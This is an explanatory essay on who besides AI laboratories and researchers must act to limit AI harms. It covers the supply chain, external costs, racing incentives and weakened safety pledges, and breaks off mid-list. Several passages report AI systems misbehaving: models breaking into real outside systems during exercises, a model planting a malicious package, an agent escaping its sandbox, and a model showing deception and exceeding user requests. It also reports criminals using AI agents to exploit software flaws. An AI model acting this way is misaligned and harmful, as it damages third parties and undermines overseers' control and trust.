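# Who besides AI laboratories and academic researchers must act to limit harms as AI capabilities grow

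## How growing AI capabilities cause harm, and who is involved

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and code, and can then do many different tasks, from translating a letter to writing software. A few companies, known as AI laboratories, train the most capable models and either sell access to them or publish them. These models can harm even people who have never used one, for instance when a criminal uses a model to break into the computers that hold their medical records. AI governance is the study and practice of deciding who should act to limit such harm, and how.

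### Capability scaling

Capability scaling is the growth in what AI models can do as developers add computing power, data and better training methods. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, found that computing power for the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year and training data about 2.5-fold, while better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Together, the added computing power and better methods had the same effect as increasing computing power ten- to thirtyfold a year. Ability does not rise in the same proportion, though, and researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular skill will appear.

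Training a general-purpose model adjusts one large set of numbers, the model's weights, which it uses for law, chemistry and programming alike. Whatever makes the model better at following a long chain of reasoning therefore tends to help with any task that requires one. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American laboratory, reported testing several models on about 7,000 entry points into existing software and grading the results on five levels of severity. Two earlier models each managed a single crash at level three. The new one, Claude Mythos Preview, reached level five, full control of the program, on ten separate and fully patched targets. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

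By November, AI capabilities spanned even more fields. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one underlying model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. That same month, a researcher at the security firm Calif used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to find a critical flaw in the programming language Java in about an hour, spending less than $200 on computing. By Calif's count, Java runs at 90% of Fortune 500 companies (Otto, 2026, *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*).

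A new AI capability causes harm only when someone misuses it, a fault goes uncaught, or a great many people adopt it at once. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, starts from the sceptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch judged that the jump in exploiting flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

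### Three kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks along roughly those lines.

Deliberate misuse is the easiest cause of harm to picture, because somebody intends the harm. Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, relayed that company's account of hackers with links to China who set AI agents to work on MONAI Label, a medical imaging program. (An AI agent is a model with tools that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.) The agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the intruders gained full control of a university's server, and other users still had no patched release to install. Ordinary criminals use AI agents too. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes extortionists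 who ran human-approved AI workflows against an estimated 62 organisations.

Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended. Models fabricate information, write faulty code and give misleading advice, and agents increase the risk because they may act before a human can step in. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to agents choosing how to reach the goals that humans set. They cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* about a rogue agent that hacked a rival platform by itself.

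No single act causes broad social effects. Job losses are the usual example, but the evidence for them was limited when Bengio and colleagues reviewed it in late 2025. They found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Power can also become concentrated gradually. Laboratories that bundle their models with programming tools and specialised features make it hard for customers to leave, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls lock-in. Even if each customer chose sensibly, their combined choices make the economy depend on a few suppliers.

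A remedy for one of these harms can be useless against another. A filter that refuses dangerous requests might stop an extortionist, but it will not catch an invented drug dose in the answer to an innocent question. Nor will it help when ten thousand firms each hire one fewer junior writer, because that harm doesn't involve a dangerous request.

### From the chip maker to the hospital

In a hypothetical case of misuse, a chip maker sells processors to a cloud company, which rents them to a laboratory. The laboratory trains a general-purpose model that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software. A small security firm builds a code-checking service on top of the model. One of the firm's customers works for an extortion gang, and he uses the service to look for flaws in a patient-records program that many hospitals run. Some days later, one hospital loses access to its records.

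A chip maker knows who ordered its processors and how many, but not what they compute. It can choose its customers, but it has little control over how the processors are used after delivery, and it loses no money if that use disrupts a hospital.

The cloud company sees more, including how much computing the laboratory rents, for how long, and who pays. It can also switch the machines off, though it would then lose a very large customer. The two may also have other ties. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stresses that one organisation often holds several roles, as when a cloud provider also trains models and distributes applications. Chip makers, data-centre operators and cloud companies are together called infrastructure providers.

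The laboratory's staff know the model better than anyone else. They have tested it, know many of its weak points, and decide on its safeguards, which are measures built into or around a model to stop harmful use or behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a real example. The company wrote that without safeguards people could misuse the model to cause serious damage, so it routed queries on some topics to a weaker model. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Vetted defenders got the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. The laboratory in the invented case cannot see why someone makes a request. A request to check a program for flaws reads much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. If the laboratory is too lax, it could damage its reputation and perhaps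 face a lawsuit, and if it is too strict, it could lose customers.

The security firm is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or in a service it offers. It knows who its customers are, or could find out. It can keep logs, close accounts, and ask customers to prove that they own the code they submit. But it depends on the laboratory for its understanding of the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same asymmetry under European law, where model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while downstream companies are better placed to understand how people will use the product. If the attack comes to light, the firm could lose its access to the model, and its whole business as a result.

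(Terms differ here, which causes some confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the deployer broadly, much as above. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the EU's AI Act, under which the deployer is whoever uses the system "under its authority" and the security firm would probably count as a provider. Reed and colleagues call the Act's deployer the user.)

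In this story, only the user, who works for the gang, knows what the request is for. He could simply stop. He risks prison if the police can identify and reach him, but otherwise very little.

The remaining party is the hospital, which never bought the AI service and may never have heard of the laboratory. It knows its wards and equipment, but often not every component of its software. When the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned about the Java flaw in November 2026, it told organisations to look for copies of Java bundled inside other companies' programs (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug*). If it has the money and the staff, a hospital can separate its networks, keep backups and install patches, though it must wait for the maker of its records program to write a patch for that program. *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) attributes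 the sector's exposure to regulatory failures, funding constraints and industry consolidation.

The hospital's patients stand to lose the most, followed by the hospital itself. In October 2026, a cybersecurity problem forced the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). AI may have had nothing to do with that incident, but the disruption for patients would look the same if it had.

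The Java flaw shows how events can go better when the people who find a flaw want it fixed. Calif's researchers withheld details that would have helped attackers target particular products, and Oracle, which maintains a widely used version of Java, had a patch available on the day of the announcement. Hospitals still had to rush to install it, but their national association knew of no effect on operations beyond the work of responding (Inquisitr, *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, Kovacs's *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (2026) reported attempts to exploit the flaw but no confirmed success. In the invented case, the gang finds the flaw first, so the hospital gets neither a patch nor a warning.

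Reed and colleagues conclude from the general structure of such chains that "no single actor in the chain has a complete picture". The laboratory understands the model, the customer knows what it is used for, and the hospital knows what will fail.

### External costs and open-weight models

The harm to the hospital is what economists call an external cost, meaning harm from an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it and profit from it. As a hypothetical example, suppose stricter customer checks would cost the security firm $1 million a year and spare hospitals and patients $10 million a year in expected losses, of which the firm would have had to pay only $200,000. The checks would save ten times what they cost, but the firm would recover only a fifth of what it spent on them. A firm that considers only its own accounts will therefore skip the checks, even if it is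 neither malicious nor careless about money.

A hospital that saves money on backups also shifts some of the risk onto others. Part falls on its patients, and part on the neighbouring hospitals that would have to take in its ambulances during an outage.

In the example so far, the laboratory has kept its model on machines it controls. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Bengio and colleagues list several benefits: researchers can examine such a model closely, developers with little money can adapt it to needs such as a minority language, and users can keep sensitive data on their own devices. But users can also remove its safeguards with a little more training, and can do so unmonitored. If the gang had an equally capable open-weight model, it would need neither the laboratory's permission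 nor an account with the security firm. The remaining obstacles would be the cloud company, if the gang rented machines from one, and whatever defences the records program and the hospital had.

How much this matters depends on the gap between closed and open-weight models. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, a laboratory that restricts a dangerous capability gives the rest of society some months to prepare, which helps only if someone uses the time.

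### The other actors, and the question

Several groups outside the chain can change what happens in it. Academic safety researchers develop methods for testing models and making them safer, but cannot require anyone to use these methods. Regulators write and enforce rules, and might require the security firm to verify its customers. External auditors check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether it meets its duties. Courts decide afterwards who must compensate the hospital and its patients. Insurers cover part of a possible loss for a premium, and can demand precautions first. Defenders, such as security teams, software makers and public agencies, find and fix flaws in exposed systems. Civil society organisations, such as patients' groups and trade unions, press companies and legislators to act. Foreign governments are involved because the laboratory, the gang and the hospital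 may be in three different countries.

The question is whether laboratories and academic safety researchers, with the powers and incentives they have now, can keep the harm to affected people within tolerable limits if everyone else carries on as before. Affected people are those who bear the effects of an AI system, whether or not they use it. The answer may differ for misuse, malfunction and broad social effects.

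Laboratories are very probably necessary, since nobody else can change how a model is trained or study it before release, but their contribution can still fall far short of enough. Who is to blame for a harm is a separate question from who can prevent it. In the hospital case, the extortionist is plainly to blame, but no sensible plan relies on him to prevent the attack. The hospital may have done nothing wrong and still be the only party that can keep a usable copy of its records. So if laboratories and researchers cannot prevent the harm alone, it does not follow that they are at fault or that they may do less. The practical question is which other parties could prevent the rest of the harm, and how.

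## Whether laboratories can prevent the harms alone

The argument that laboratories cannot prevent the harms alone has five premises. The first two describe what weakens a laboratory's motive to act. Others bear much of the cost of the harm, so a laboratory gains too little by preventing it, and a laboratory that slows down to be careful loses customers to rivals. The other three describe limits that would apply even to a laboratory that cared only about safety. Capabilities spread to developers who take less care, safeguards sometimes fail, and some harms depend on uses that a laboratory cannot see.

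### Who pays for the harm

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) takes the example of an AI tool that writes computer code. If the code has security flaws, the programmers who used the tool end up with a worse product. The people who run the finished software suffer more, although they never used the tool, and they have little recourse against the company that built it. They would struggle to trace a loss back to the tool, since the programmer who failed to check the code may be liable too. Each of them may lose too little to justify a lawsuit, even when the total is very large. A flaw in widely used software could also cause losses too large for any one company to pay. Programmers may not pay extra for a safer tool because, as Kolt points out, they may be unable to judge how secure its code is.

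However, laboratories do suffer from some of the harm their models cause. If a model invents facts or deletes a customer's files, the customer may leave, and a public scandal can drive away staff and investors as well. This gives laboratories a fairly strong incentive to prevent malfunctions that affect paying customers. The incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on a hospital that never bought the service, and almost absent when thousands of firms decide not to hire junior writers.

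### Two laboratories in a race

Kolt also attributes weak safety work to competition. A laboratory that holds back its most impressive system can lose reputation and revenue, so the firms most willing to take risks may come to dominate the field.

In a simple hypothetical game that illustrates the mechanism, two laboratories, A and B, are each about to release a model, and each can either test it fully or rush it out. The numbers represent the value of the release to each laboratory.

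| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If laboratory A expects laboratory B to test, A would get 8 by testing and 10 by rushing, so it rushes. If A expects B to rush, A would get 2 by testing and 5 by rushing, so it still rushes. B reasons the same way, so both get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had tested. This can happen even if neither laboratory is reckless, and neither can fix it alone, because a laboratory that tests while the other rushes gets 2 instead of 5.

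Suppose somebody imposes a penalty for rushing. Against a rival that tests, rushing brings 10 minus the penalty, which is less than the 8 from testing if the penalty exceeds 2. Against a rival that rushes, it brings 5 minus the penalty, which is less than the 2 from testing if the penalty exceeds 3. A penalty above 3 therefore makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 2 and 3, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. With a penalty of 2.5, A would test if it expected B to test (8 against 7.5), but rush if it expected B to rush (2.5 against 2). These are expected penalties, so if inspectors caught only one rushed release in four, the fine would have to exceed 12 for the expected penalty to exceed 3.

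Real laboratories release models repeatedly, which gives them a reason to test that the single game leaves out. A laboratory that rushes today gains 2 once, but if its rival responds by rushing from then on, it loses 3 in every later round. It therefore does better to keep testing as long as it values each round at more than 0.4 times the round before, which is not a demanding condition. But this only works if each laboratory can tell whether the other really tested, which is hard to tell from a release date. It also fails if one release could bring a lasting lead, because the rival could then no longer retaliate.

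Even a laboratory with no rivals may skip the tests. Suppose it earns 12 by releasing at once and 11 by testing first, because the delay costs 1. An untested release also causes expected harm of 6 to outsiders, which testing would have prevented, but the laboratory expects to pay only 0.5 of that. It therefore skips the tests, because releasing at once leaves it with 11.5 rather than 11. Once the full harm to outsiders is counted, releasing at once is worth only 6, while testing is still worth 11. The laboratory would choose to test only if it had to bear more than a sixth of the harm.

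Competing laboratories would welcome a government rule requiring both to test, because it would raise each one's payoff from 5 to 8. The laboratory without rivals would resist the same rule, because it would lower its payoff by 0.5. Requests from laboratories for common rules are therefore good evidence that competition is a problem for them, but the rules they request may still fall short of what outsiders need.

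### How fast capabilities spread

A laboratory can keep a capability away from criminals only while nobody else offers it. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading models at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute estimated the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months. For overall capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May.

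These numbers depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune models to public questions, so public benchmarks may understate the gap. Even ten months is a short time for a hospital to replace old software.

One company may release a model that another would judge too dangerous to publish. *Beyond the binary*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, describes a case from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept it behind safeguards. The Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download an updated version of its R1 model, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure how much a model could help someone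 make weapons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Theft can also lead to harm, because a thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it without any of the laboratory's safeguards. Laboratories may be unable to stop the best-equipped thieves by themselves. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protection against the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

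One reply is that the leading laboratories partly determine how fast the others move. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that improvements in closed systems often inform open research, so the followers might slow down if the leaders did, though nobody seems to know by how much. Laboratories also choose whether to publish their models. If they all declined to publish dangerous ones, those models could spread only through theft and leaks. But every laboratory would have to hold back at once, including those that use free models to win customers from the leaders.

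### Failed safeguards and hidden uses

Attackers keep finding ways around developers' safeguards, even as those safeguards improve. Bengio and colleagues' update reports that the success rate of one common kind of attack is falling slowly, but skilled attackers who can try repeatedly still often succeed.

Laboratories use several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release. If three layers each stopped nine attacks in ten and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would succeed. Someone who could try a thousand times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a trick that gets past one layer may also get past the next. A laboratory can close the account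 of anyone who keeps trying, but that person can open another account or download an open-weight model.

Safeguards cannot respond to information that the laboratory does not have, such as whether the person who submits a program for checking owns it. Laboratories do detect some misuse. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, credited OpenAI with regular reports on malicious uses that it had disrupted. Laboratories could detect more if they demanded proof of identity or read more of their customers' traffic, though this would somewhat reduce privacy. But even complete surveillance would not help with broad social effects, which involve no suspicious requests.

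### What companies promised the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, to share information about risks and to protect unreleased model weights.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

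The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but it could not exceed 21% with eleven companies at zero and none meeting more than two of the three indicators.) Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. But all 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. This pattern roughly fits the argument from external costs, since customers want to know what a model can do and have less reason to ask how well its developer guards the weights.

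Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024, so their scores measure how much an outsider could confirm. The scores cannot show how many promises the companies broke, because a company with excellent security may have good reason to keep quiet about it, and some of the 16 train few models of their own. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and a hospital that wanted to rely on them could have confirmed only about half of what the average company had promised.

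### How the promises have fared since

More companies now publish safety policies, but the most demanding promises have become weaker. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had a policy for their most advanced models, more than double the number a year earlier, according to Bengio and colleagues' update. Seven experts reviewed nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and the French laboratory Mistral failed.

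Grades like these are matters of judgement, but the retreat is documented. In the terms of the game, OpenAI reserved the right to rush if a rival did. Fortune (2025) quoted a clause in OpenAI's policy that allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. It argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted at length in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An Anthropic executive also said,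 in remarks relayed by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic also reports in its announcement that the old policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the game, because one laboratory's caution spread to others. By Anthropic's account, other parts of the policy failed. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible without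 collective action.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, and that some now saw all such commitments as worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, since the filters built under the old policy still exist. But Anthropic withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep, and revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Outsiders cannot safely plan around the company's promises, because it can rewrite them at any time.

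### The summer and autumn of 2026

Laboratories also caused harm during their own tests. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. No deployer or criminal was involved, and the laboratory controlled the model, the task and the network connection. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the cases, but the owners of the outside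 systems had no warning before the break-ins.

In a similar accident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot (2026) counted OpenAI among several firms whose agents had hacked other organisations. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own policy calls "critical".

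OpenAI's response is the best evidence that a laboratory will delay training and devote computing power to monitoring without a law to force it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold when the company published the account on August 18. New monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. But Anthropic, a rival, had said days earlier that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

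On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond users' requests without checking with them (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any training run of this kind on their most advanced models.

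OpenAI gave up a finished product, which the one-round game would not predict. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if only outsiders stood to lose. The company was also under pressure. TechSpot noted that the August slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This suggests that laboratories sometimes hold back, particularly after a public accident, but that outsiders cannot rely on them to do so.

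### Whether laboratories could agree to slow down

If rivalry is the obstacle, the laboratories could try slowing down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September 2026 (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A few days later he publicly backed "pacing" and accepted that it would have drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). This fits the game, since each laboratory prefers 8 to 5. But a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. A laboratory that breaks it while its rival keeps it still gets 10, so an agreement needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it.

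An agreement between laboratories to slow AI development may also be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Supporting the same idea in public is not obviously an agreement, and the suit may fail. It still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting with their competitors.

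Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions can make sense, depending on what the laboratories want to agree on. Laboratories can share a test method or a warning about an attack without taking anything away from customers, but if they jointly delay a model, customers have to wait for it. Good motives may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

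A waiver would remove that risk, but it could also protect an agreement that benefited the laboratories more than the public, for instance by keeping out new competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If a government ordered the delay, the laboratories would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other.

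OpenAI has continued to press for shared standards and has said it will work on voluntary ones with other laboratories "with or without government support". Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Unless both were specified, a laboratory could not tell whether a rival had complied.

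Even a precise agreement would bind only the companies that signed it. If the leading closed laboratories paused for a year while open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, the open-weight developers would close a gap in cyber capabilities of six or seven months well before the pause ended. An agreement that included every developer would still leave the costs to outsiders in place. Its members would act much like a single laboratory without rivals, testing when it was profitable for the group as a whole, and none of them would bear the losses of an outsider such as a hospital.

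## What academic safety research can and cannot do

University researchers do not sell AI models, so they lose no customers when they publish bad news about one. They could therefore do some of the work that laboratories have little incentive to do. They can identify hazards, develop methods to reduce them, and criticize companies that do not employ them, but they lack the authority to make anyone use those methods and the money to apply them everywhere.

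*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society. In one of its examples, researchers who analysed posts on a ChatGPT forum saw talk of emotional dependence rise sharply nearly six months before journalists reported it. In another, entrants in a large competition found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Both results were useful, but neither obliged a company to do anything.

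### What researchers study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly about models that produce text. Each paper had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

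The team searched titles and abstracts for 23 terms, such as "risk", "privacy" and "evaluation", to find research on safety and reliability. That removed about half the papers. A language model then checked the rest and excluded most of them, leaving 1,178 papers, of which 795 came from universities and 383 from companies. The model also sorted the papers into eight categories. Company research increasingly fell into testing and alignment (making a model behave as intended), both of which mostly happen before release.

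A separate keyword search of all 9,439 papers looked for high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, hiring, misinformation, persuasion and false statements. Only 4% of corporate papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of academic ones (217 of 3,578) matched. The corporate and academic totals add up to less than 9,439 because Strauss and colleagues credited each institution only with its share of a paper's authors. Just 22 papers dealt with persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and none covered addiction.

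The percentages are shares of all generative-AI papers, including those that only tried to make models better, so they do not mean that 94% of academic safety research ignored high-stakes uses. The search was also crude. Its listed medical terms were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could have missed a paper about patients and drug doses. The sample leaves out Chinese and European laboratories, every other university, and independent institutes. It also omits the safety reports that companies publish with their models, and any work they do not publish. The exact figures therefore deserve little trust, but better keywords would change the general picture only if they found far more papers.

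A newer count is no more encouraging. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 0.8% drew on evidence from deployed systems, 0.4% audited one, and 11% mentioned harm to people. The 11% figure is low partly because the study defined safety narrowly and put most work on bias in a separate ethics category. But 78% of the ethics papers mentioned harm to people and under 5% used evidence from deployed systems, so a lack of interest in such harm is unlikely to be the only reason this evidence is rare.

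*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched about 18,000 papers from the top AI conferences of 2025 and found ten on harm to users' thinking or mental health. Two were about addiction, and none were about the loss of skills. Psychologists and doctors mostly publish elsewhere, so these counts reflect what computer scientists study, and computer scientists are the people most likely to design a remedy.

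### Obstacles for outside researchers

A company can see how people use its model, which answers go wrong and what users do next, but outsiders mostly cannot. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72% of the AI researchers surveyed named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier. The respondents were members of a group that campaigns for access, so the share may differ among researchers in general. Some researchers get data from users instead. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data company paid volunteers to hand over their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, including conversations about health and money. People who agree to that may differ from people who refuse, and their histories don't cover an AI tool that runs inside a hospital's software.

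Unreleased models are even harder to study. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic at first offered their newest models only to small groups of trusted partners, and OpenAI's customers needed the Trump administration's approval (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Allied governments may also have to wait. In September, the White House wanted American officials to review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, though Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed reports of a reversal in October. Companies do give selected outsiders access, but largely on their own terms. Apollo Research, which tests models, complained in December that OpenAI had narrowed its access during a four-month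 pilot (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

Computing is expensive too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the processors that train and run models, at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. These limits rule out experiments on how a very large model develops during training, but they matter much less for interviewing patients or checking a product's answers. Open-weight models also let academics study the internal workings of a fairly capable system at modest cost.

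Testing a product can also violate its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, including attempts to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess national security threats. Researchers who tried risked a ban or a lawsuit. American copyright law also restricts research on protected systems, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the exemptions for researchers as limited. The Coalition adds that large laboratories have sent aggressive subpoenas to small non-profits.

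*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that, unusually for science, the industry that might face regulation both controls the data and is a major funder of the research. The Coalition complains that the remaining money comes increasingly from funders close to Silicon Valley, who prefer work on distant existential threats to work on present harms. Silva's count does not clearly support this, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers concerned deceptive models, methods for controlling them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. But much of that work appears outside conferences, so the funding may still have shifted.

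AI laboratories also draw researchers away from universities. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) describes colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for companies whose staff use models months before the public does. A researcher who moves may well do better safety work there, but the public loses an independent critic.

### A cheap and reliable fix

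Suppose all these obstacles disappeared, and a university published a method tomorrow that stops AI models from inventing drug doses. It costs $10,000 per model, always works and has no side effects. No patient is safer that evening. Several other parties have to act first:

- The laboratory must notice the paper, test the method on its own model and release a new version.
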